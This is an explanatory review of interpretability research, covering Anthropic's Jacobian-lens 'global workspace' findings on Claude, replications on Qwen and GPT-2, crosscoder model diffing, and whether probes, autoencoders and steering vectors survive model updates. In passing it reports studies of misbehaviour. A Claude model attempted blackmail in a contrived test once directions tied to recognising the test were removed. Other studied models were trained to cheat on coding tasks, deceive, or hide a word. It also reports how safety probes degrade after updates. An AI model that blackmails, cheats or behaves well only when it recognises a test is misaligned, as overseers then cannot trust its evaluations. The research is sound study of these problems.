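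On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" direction and how much along the "ant" direction, and exchanged the two amounts. With $V$ for the two directions side by side, $c$ for the two amounts and $\sigma$ for the exchange:

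$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

If the amounts were 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The "J-space" is defined using J-lens vectors, one direction for each token in the vocabulary. There are more of these vectors than the activation has dimensions, so combining enough of them can usually produce any activation. The researchers therefore include only what they can build by adding together a few J-lens vectors, typically 25 at most, in non-negative amounts. They call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. By this definition, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

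### The experiments on Claude

The paper's evidence comes from Anthropic's models, although its title refers to language models in general. Most results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

| Experiment | Claude model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to think of a sport, country or other item, then swap the item before it answers | Sonnet 4.5 | The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
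| Swap the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step factual questions | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | The answer changed to match in 54%, 70% and 70% of trials |
| Read the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | Opus 4.5 | 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order, at successively later layers |
| Make the same swap under different questions, such as a country's capital and its language | Sonnet 4.5 | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials |
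| Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | Sonnet 4.5 | It named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish |
| Remove the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token | Sonnet 4.5 | Two-step reasoning fell to near zero, while multiple-choice questions and grammar judgements hardly suffered |
| Do the same while the model describes its experiences | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | The descriptions became flatter and more mechanical |

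One comparison is especially good evidence that the J-space has a special role. The researchers took the model's representation of a concept, found by a separate method, and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Although the inside part held only 6% to 7% of the variation, swapping it put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part at the same strength.

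They also looked for the features of a "global workspace", a shared channel that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain. About 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any point. The model's MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors up to ten times as strongly as random directions, which would help the information reach many parts of the network.

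Results already varied between concepts and between Claude models. In the fourth experiment, swapping countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping numbers never worked at normal strength. In the experiment on experiences, Haiku 4.5's text lost coherence before its tone changed.

The paper lists several limitations:

- The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest.
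- It gives a list of concepts without showing how they relate to one another.
- Some lists make no sense, and nobody has measured how often.
- The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers. Perhaps nothing is there, or perhaps the method can't read it.
- Nobody knows what causes a concept to enter the J-space, or how to predict which tasks will use it.

The researchers studied mainly large, finished commercial models, which is the most important limitation when applying their findings to other models. They also found the J-space in a base model, but don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich version, a weaker one or none.

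### The replication on Qwen

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the paper, and shared a draft in advance. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) reports a replication he did with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They computed the lens from 25 passages, each 128 tokens long, from the Pile, a public collection of text. They left out the first four tokens of each passage, where activations were unusually large.

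| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind while it copies text | Moderate success |
| Grouping layers by the similarity of their J-lens vectors | Similar blocks to Claude's, but less distinct |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
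| Association | Low scores, but counted as a success |
| Multi-step factual recall | Some effect, with a simpler explanation |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The last six rows correspond to the six kinds of prompt that Anthropic used to compare lenses. Nanda's team had to write new prompts suited to Qwen's abilities and did little to refine them. For the association test, their data listed only one correct answer. They count it as a success despite the scores because relevant words ranked much higher than others in the examples they read by hand.

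The problem with multi-step recall arises when, for example, a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might first work out "France" and then look up its capital, but it might also represent "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a general direction for capitals. In that case, swapping "France" for "China" would directly turn "Paris" into something like "Beijing", even if the model had never worked out the country as a separate step.

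If the model goes through "France" first, swapping the country should change the answer at some layers where swapping the capital does not yet. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found this pattern in Sonnet 4.5, where swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. On Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. The result is not evidence that Qwen takes the middle step, but it doesn't show that Qwen skips it.

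Nanda suggests that the lens failed on poetry and arithmetic either because Qwen is a weaker model or because the team made a mistake. The small number of passages probably didn't cause the failures. On Sonnet 4.5, the lens beat both of the methods it was compared with using as few as 10 passages, and using 1,000 improved it only modestly, although this might not be true of Qwen. A more informative test would start with sums that Qwen reliably gets right without writing out its working. If another method found the intermediate numbers and the lens did not, the problem would be with the lens. Anthropic ran this kind of check on Opus 4.5 by patching in average activations for each number, and found that the same layers mattered.

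Nanda concludes that the team replicated the paper's "core claims" on Qwen. That seems generous for the most important claim, that a model stores the intermediate steps of its reasoning in a form the lens can read. Nanda found the experiments that changed multi-step answers, poems and arithmetic among the most convincing evidence on Claude, but on Qwen these tests failed or had a simpler explanation. The clearest success was on multilingual prompts, where Nanda found the original evidence only "mildly interesting", partly because a word and its translation probably have similar directions anyway. The team did compare English words with Chinese ones as a control, so the result is still some evidence. But Nanda also says that someone who already suspected such a space existed, as Nanda did, needed little persuading.

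Nanda is more doubtful about experiments in which Claude writes a long answer after an intervention. In one, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a contrived scenario that tempts it to blackmail an executive. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda points out that the intervention might only stop the model from writing such words, and that their absence from its answer might then change how it acts. Nanda still expects some real effect, because before the intervention the model attempted no blackmail even in the runs where it did not mention a test.

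#### A finding that depends on the vocabulary

Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, and a single one can express a whole phrase. The Qwen team also found that on ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence", which Anthropic hadn't found. For example, these tokens appeared after a first line that could be either prose or verse, shortly before "song" or "poem".

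The team tested whether these tokens mattered by steering the model away from them. Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one steered example it listed the health benefits of eggs instead. The team picked the examples by hand, and removing the directions without pushing further against them had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary and says that steering might just be damaging the model.

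If the finding is right, a model's vocabulary can limit the comparison. Claude might have the same representation, but the lens could display it only if Claude's vocabulary had a single token for it. Two models could therefore share a mechanism and still give different lists. A word that appears on both lists also doesn't show that both models use it in the same way.

The team also tried the method on a much larger open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Fitting the lens to four passages took about an hour on eight high-end graphics chips, and the lens "seemed to do reasonably" in tests. The team did not check its performance carefully, so the trial mainly shows that the method is practical to run at that scale.

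### The negative result on GPT-2

A self-described beginner compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million). The comparison used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own predicted next token at each layer. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and did better at only 1 of 23 in the medium model, where the typical ranks differed by one (220 and 221).

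The work was careful for a beginner's. Setting the Jacobian to the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens, as it should, and the computed rates of change matched those measured by nudging the network directly. Using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference to the results.

The tester also caught a misleading win. When all but the largest 1% of entries in the Jacobian were deleted, the lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it put only nine different tokens in first place across all 60 prompts, and they were generic filler. A lens can score well on this test by ranking common tokens highly whatever the activation contains.

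However, the Jacobian lens is not meant for ranking the next token, and the GPT-2 result agrees with what Anthropic found on Claude, at least on this measure. When Anthropic ran the same kind of comparison on Claude, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses tested at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a lens that jumps to the answer hides the steps before it. In the question about the spider, a lens that showed "8" at every layer would do very well on the GPT-2 test but reveal nothing about how the model got there.

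The tester also checked the tokens one to five places ahead, which seems fairer because the Jacobian lens takes later tokens into account. The lens still did much worse. But it is supposed to find what a model could say if the occasion arose, and often the model never says it. For example, the text that follows a question about legs need not include "spider". A fair test would use prompts that depend on a known unspoken step, as Anthropic's did, but GPT-2 may be too weak to answer many of those.

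The logit lens is also hard to outperform on GPT-2. Earlier research found that it works reasonably well there, better than on some other models. Anthropic never claimed to have found a J-space in models this small. The result is therefore weak evidence against the main claim, but it is a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens for every model and purpose.

Results from GPT-2 suggest that the lens's settings need adjusting for each model. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the lens's typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, from 8,320 to 408, although the lens still lost every comparison. On Claude, leaving out the first several tokens didn't meaningfully help. Anyone who used Anthropic's default settings on another model could get a poor lens and wrongly attribute the problem to the model.

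### Consciousness in the paper and the announcement

The global workspace idea comes from research on consciousness, so the paper was likely to raise the question of whether Claude is conscious. Philosophers distinguish two meanings of the word. Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. Some researchers think phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than access consciousness, while others think a system could have one without the other.

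Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the J-space does much of what access consciousness does in people. They "take no position" on how this relates to subjective experience. They also say that Claude lacks parts of the brain's supposed workspace, such as clearly separate specialist systems and signals that loop back through the same circuits.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the announcement written for the public, is equally clear that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. A headline saying that Anthropic had found Claude to be conscious, without specifying which meaning, would misrepresent both documents. But the announcement is looser in other ways that a journalist could easily repeat:

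| Topic | Announcement | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| The word "damn" appearing after Claude is told not to think of something | Claude "seems to notice when its control fails" | A tentative reading, because the instruction itself might have caused the word to appear |
| Removing the J-space | Researchers tried deleting it "entirely" | They removed the ten strongest vectors at each token in a range of layers, sparing words the model was likely to say next |
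| Deliberate and automatic decisions | Researchers can now make a meaningful distinction between them | Nobody can predict whether a given task will use the J-space |

The announcement also describes concepts as on Claude's "mind" and Claude as "privately" noticing things. These descriptions are based on certain words ranking high on a list, and sometimes also on an experiment showing that the corresponding direction affects the answer.

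*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2026, contains Nanda's review and two responses on consciousness. The more enthusiastic response is by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark and say Claude has many of the ingredients that, on a computational view, point to some degree of consciousness. They expect the supposed mystery of subjective experience to disappear once scientists understand the processing in enough detail. They also stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

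Their comments led Anthropic to run new experiments. They had asked whether the J-space behaves like human awareness, which a faint stimulus tends to enter either fully or not at all. Anthropic fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

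Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims that people could confuse when they use the word "workspace". They think there is strong evidence for the weakest claim, that some representations are available for report and reasoning. They see only suggestive signs of a stronger claim, that these representations form one connected system with shared mechanisms. The paper does not show the strongest claim, that the system has the structure described by the theory, including specialist modules that all receive the same information.

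Butlin and colleagues also see a problem with the evidence that J-lens vectors have unusually wide effects inside the model. The method finds directions by their influence on the model's later output, so one would expect it to pick influential ones. These could still work through largely unrelated mechanisms. Butlin and colleagues remain "highly uncertain" about whether Claude has experiences, although they call the work the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability has produced. Nanda offers no strong opinion on whether the comparison with a global workspace is right, and reports that the paper did little to change an already very uncertain view of machine consciousness.

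### Which parts have support beyond Claude?

The best-supported finding is that, in at least one model from another developer, the lens finds meaningful words in the middle layers that are not just the next token, and changing some of them changes the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also cite two studies that predate the lens and point the same way. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to find English-like intermediate steps when Llama 2 models processed other languages. Li and colleagues used it to read the unspoken middle step of two-part questions, and redirected the answer by patching that step. These studies give some support to the claim about intermediate steps, which the Qwen test of factual recall could not do.

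Much less evidence supports the claim that these words belong to a workspace. The reported Qwen experiments did not include the Spanish passage, the removal of the strongest J-lens vectors, the limit on unrelated words or the measurements of how widely the network spreads J-space information. The only structural test was the grouping of layers, and Qwen's blocks were less distinct than Claude's. Nanda was not convinced of all the paper's finer claims about the J-space, and suspects that some may not hold in other models. The discussion of consciousness depends on those finer claims, so for now it is about Claude, even when it refers to "language models".

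Butlin and colleagues write that there is no reason to think these features are unique to Claude. This is a sensible expectation, because any model that answers questions in several steps could benefit from storing a result once and using it in many ways, and this benefit doesn't depend on Anthropic's training. But the same reasoning would have predicted success on arithmetic in Qwen. The missing experiments are fairly easy to run, because the website Neuronpedia already hosts a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and Anthropic has released its code and prompts. Someone could swap "Spanish" for "French" in Qwen and see whether it names the wrong language while continuing to write in the right one.

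## Do findings survive fine-tuning and new versions?

Much open research uses base models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, but people talk to post-trained models, which developers regularly replace with new versions. A correct finding about the model in a paper may therefore not hold for a later chatbot.

Whether a finding survives depends largely on how the developer made the new version. Fine-tuning continues training from the old weights, so head 3 of layer 12 in the new model started out as head 3 of layer 12 in the old one and may still have the same function. If the new model was trained from scratch, its head 3 of layer 12 did not develop from the old one, even if both models have the same product name.

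Earlier work suggests that some findings survive fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites a study in which the same components of a model kept track of which thing has which property before and after fine-tuning, only more strongly afterwards. But it also cites a study in which the way a model computes refusals depended on the post-training method.

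### One dictionary for two models

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two versions. Its main tool is the crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns a single list of features for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works for a base model and its chat version:

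1. Run the same text through both models and save the activations at the same layer.
2. Use an encoder to combine each pair of activations into one list of feature strengths, $f_j$, most of which are zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activation from that list. Every feature $j$ has two vectors, one per model, and $b$ is a constant offset:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

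4. Train the encoder and decoders to make both reconstructions accurate while keeping few features active.
5. Compare the lengths, or norms, of each feature's two vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base vector has no use and should shrink towards zero, which gives a score near 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only from 0.9 up, base-only up to 0.1, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. The features and norms in this example are invented:

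| Feature | Base norm | Chat norm | $\Delta$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Requests for dangerous instructions | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.975 | Chat-only |
| Website menus | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| Apologies | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | None of the three |

### Features that only looked new

A crosscoder of the original design labelled 3,176 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as chat-only. Minder and colleagues found that about two thirds of these features were artefacts, because the base model also represented those concepts.

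The cause was the sparsity penalty, the part of training that keeps few features active. The original design uses an L1 penalty, which charges each feature its strength times the combined length of its two vectors:

$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

If a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, keeping its base vector may add more to the training penalty than it removes from the error. Training then shrinks the vector to zero, and the concept looks new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

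The penalty also allows "latent decoupling", in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose a shared feature has strength 3 and two vectors of length 1, one for each model. Its penalty is $3 \times (1+1) = 6$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that together replace it have the same total penalty, $3 \times (0+1) + 3 \times (1+0) = 6$. Because the penalties are equal, training does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description.

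To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and asked how well its chat vector could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiplier $\beta$ that gave the best fit, did the same for the chat model, and divided one by the other:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

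A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Other crosscoders were trained with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of that fixed number instead of one, so training favours a single shared feature.

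The table shows how many features each design labelled as new in the later model, and how many of those labels were false, meaning that the ratio exceeded 0.6.

| Versions compared | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
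| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK labels far fewer features as new than L1 does, but it ranks them better. Among the 3,176 Gemma features with the highest norm scores in each crosscoder, 301 from BatchTopK had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 from L1.

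The features that survived this check also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features' chat vectors to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, adding the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the lower-scoring half. Adding all the features closed only 59% of the gap over full replies, so the crosscoder missed much of what post-training had changed.

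About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, so someone who feeds a chat model plain text without those markers could miss much of what post-training added. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old concept that is now active in new situations, and Minder and colleagues consider this an open problem. They studied only the middle layers of small models.

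### Narrow fine-tuning

Medical training may have changed the model even where the table shows zeros. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason for the zeros. Narrow fine-tuning often makes small, rare changes to the activations. These changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, so a crosscoder with limited capacity uses nearly all of it for shared features.

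Their version adds a training term that rewards the dictionary for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models need not share, and only these features can contribute to the prediction. Part of the training text is each model's own answers to ordinary prompts, which bring out differences in behaviour.

Kassem and colleagues tested a method that uses sparse autoencoders to find features specific to a fine-tuned model. They applied it to ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some of these models had been trained to believe a false fact or to conceal a word. Others had picked up a preference from sequences of numbers, or behaved badly in general after training on narrowly harmful data. For each model, the researchers examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version, and found features that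 strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when used for steering. The method did better than others based on sparse autoencoders, but only as well as methods that use no learned dictionary.

This was easier than checking a new chatbot because the researchers knew what each model had learned, and so which behaviour to look for. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, though leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

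### Distilled reasoning models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on three Qwen models and their distilled versions, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model. The original and distilled models shared most features. The features that seemed specific to the distilled models included some for self-correction, often active on the word "wait", and some for checking a result. Steering with one feature made a distilled model produce extremely long reasoning about "What is 5-1?".

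Their crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so the claim that these features are unique to distilled models needs checking with the corrected method. In another experiment, removing reasoning features lowered the scores of words such as "wait" in the distilled model and hardly affected the base model. But they had selected features with longer vectors in the distilled model, so removing those features would probably affect the base model less anyway. The steering result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on whether the feature is new.

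Single features may also be the wrong place to look for the effect of reasoning training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that such training mainly teaches a model when to use operations like backtracking. A rule that coordinates many operations over a long answer would be hard to find in a list of features.

### Claude before and after post-training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained Claude model with its base model. The researchers gave both models the same text and applied the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. In one example, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone.

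| Situation | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about the overdose, before the user asks anything | "pain", "now", "feels" | "unsafe", "dangerous", "WARNING" |
| User mentions a bereavement while asking about something practical | Words of sympathy rank high mainly once the reply begins | They often rank high while the model is still reading |
| Playing a character other than Claude | "disclaimer" and "fictional" never rank high | They frequently do |
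| Researchers begin the answer with the option that Claude disfavours | "BUT" is weak | "BUT" is strong |
| Told not to think of something while copying a sentence | Words for failure in 17% of trials, "damn" in 30% | 93% and 82% |

For a dose of 1,000 mg, the post-trained model's list included "safe" and "safely", while the base model's words stayed the same. In the examples about users' situations, the two models also gave similar replies, so their outputs alone would not have revealed that the assessment appeared earlier in the post-trained model. The researchers suggest that a post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word, which leaves room at those positions to prepare the reply.

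The J-space's contents therefore differ between the two models, and a study of the base model would have missed the early assessment. The evidence is still limited, because the bereavement test had nine prompts and the researchers chose the words to look for. The words also don't reliably predict behaviour. In 88% of the cases with a disfavoured option, Claude went on to argue for it despite the "BUT".

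Unlike these comparisons, another experiment in the paper included an intervention. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted and asked for them. After this training, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in a test about fabricated software bugs that involved no interruptions, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the J-space. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25. In a second test, about deceptive instructions, removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement.

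Later training does not always remove the effects of earlier training. In a model that researchers deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent after the first stage of fine-tuning. They became more prominent with reinforcement learning and faded only partly after safety training.

### Old sparse autoencoders on new models

The usual test is to replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Tsatsos recounts an early study in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. But for Gemma 1 2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B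 did almost as well on the chat model as SAEs trained on it.

How well SAEs carry over to a fine-tuned model can depend on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base version worked on the instruction-tuned version at five depths but did noticeably worse at the deepest layer tested.

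An SAE trained on a base model can also score well on the fine-tuned version without fitting it well. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a base SAE raised the prediction error by 0.162 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by only 0.090 in the instruction-tuned version. Predictions on the chat data may be less sensitive to the SAE's errors, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the SAE fits the instruction-tuned model better.

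These tests don't show whether a feature's label still fits. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in which base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. Features from the base model remained relevant but were active in different patterns, so a label written for the base model may no longer describe when a feature is active. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning also creates some chat-specific features that have little effect on predicting the next token. These may be the features someone studying a chatbot most wants to find, but a base SAE could miss all of them and still score well.

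### Why probes survived one test and failed another

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base model and to the original developer's chat version.

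AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, and guessing gives 0.5. On the base models, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on kinds of prompt left out of their training. On the successors, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score is $w \cdot x + b$, so changes in the activation $x$ at right angles to $w$ don't affect it. If only the angle of the turn, $\theta$, mattered, a probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 82% at 35 degrees. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the distilled models.

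Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. Duan trained four kinds of probe at six layers of two assistant models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested them after twelve updates. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. The same drop occurred in 43% of cases after light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and in 54% after fine-tuning on top of a quantized model.

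How often drops of this size occurred depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, they occurred in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the "refusal-compliance" probe. This most stable probe used XSTest, as Tsatsos's did. Tsatsos also chose the layer where the two groups were easiest to separate, while Duan tested the same six layers each time. Tsatsos's good result for harmful requests may therefore be partly due to the prompts and the choice of layer, so it isn't safe to assume that probes for other things would do as well.

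AUC can also miss a practical failure, because it measures only how a probe ranks prompts, and a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Tsatsos's probes had false-alarm rates of 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. In Duan's study, the median AUC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but with the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the share of high-stakes cases they caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

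Reinforcement learning can also make a probe out of date. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training on a coding reward. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, and the rest suggests that the information itself had become harder to read. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

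An old probe is often easy to repair for someone who has both models. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required only regaining half of the lost AUC or reaching 0.70. Probes for personal information returned almost to their original level. Someone who can use a chatbot only through its website can't make this repair, because it requires the model's activations.

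### Steering vectors

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared directions for truthfulness and refusal in base and post-trained models. The truthfulness direction was very similar in both, and a vector from the base model worked on the post-trained one. The refusal direction had changed, and the base model's vector had only limited effect on the post-trained model. That makes sense, since post-training teaches an assistant what to refuse.

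*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning by swapping them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 and between two versions of Llama 3.1. Most swaps gave the receiving model some of the gain it got from its own vectors.

### Versions trained from scratch

All these transfers were between models with a common ancestor. Tsatsos cites Anthropic research on models with hidden triggers. In that research, a direction for detecting the trigger worked across models built from the same base model but not across models built from different ones.

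Crosscoders also become harder to interpret. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small networks separately, one of them a mixture-of-experts model. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their vectors for the two models pointed in unrelated directions. The norm score can't detect this because it compares only the vectors' lengths. A modified version with some features fixed as shared did better, but some of its other "shared" features still had vectors pointing in opposite directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) takes a similar approach, with one group of features for each model and another for both.

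A tool built for one model can sometimes work on another if a map is fitted between their activations. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a linear map translated activations between two Pythia models, one with 70 million parameters and one with 160 million. A probe trained on the smaller model then worked about as well on the larger one as a probe trained directly on that model. But the two models belong to the same family and were trained on the same data.

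### What to refit, and how to cite an older finding

| Tool | New version fine-tuned from the old one | New version trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Test it at each layer and recheck the labels | Train a new one |
| Probe | Test it and reset the threshold; realign or retrain if it fails | Retrain it, or fit and test a map |
| Steering vector | Test it on the behaviour in question, especially refusal | Derive a new one, or fit and test a map |
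| Jacobian lens | Recompute it, because it depends on the later layers' weights | Recompute it |
| Crosscoder | Train one for each pair of versions | Train one, and compare directions as well as norms |
| List of attention heads | Use it as a starting point and repeat the interventions | Search again |

After refitting a tool to a fine-tuned or new model, researchers still have to retest the old finding. For example, if they found that the old model uses the information a probe reads, they have to refit the probe and repeat the intervention on the new model.

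None of these studies tests a tool on two successive releases of a commercial chatbot, and outsiders often don't know whether a new release shares a base model with the old one. "Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented the overdose as dangerous before the user asked a question" is a claim about one version and stays true after Anthropic replaces it, while "Claude does this" also covers models that nobody in the study examined. Likewise, a flaw in an older version's internal processing may be gone from the next one, or may have survived training that changed only the visible behaviour.

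## How does a deployed chatbot differ from the model that was studied?

A chatbot can behave differently from the model in a paper even if it runs on exactly the weights that the researchers analysed. Researchers usually give a short prompt to the bare network, while a chatbot combines the same network with instructions, tools, filters and software that picks each token.

Whether an interpretability finding applies to the chatbot depends partly on where each of these parts acts. If the weights differ, the network is different, and researchers would have to test the finding again. Extra text in the prompt doesn't change the weights, but it changes the activations, so a circuit that produced the answer in the study may contribute little. Software that acts after the last layer at first changes only what the user sees. But each token it picks goes back into the network as input, so a different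 token early in the reply changes the activations for the rest of it.

| Part of the product | What it changes | Findings it can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Activations | Circuits and steering effects measured without one |
| Conversation history and memory | Activations | Findings from single messages, probes trained on short text |
| Tools | Activations, through the text they add | Claims about how the model works out or recalls an answer |
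| Routing | Weights, when another model answers | All findings about the first model |
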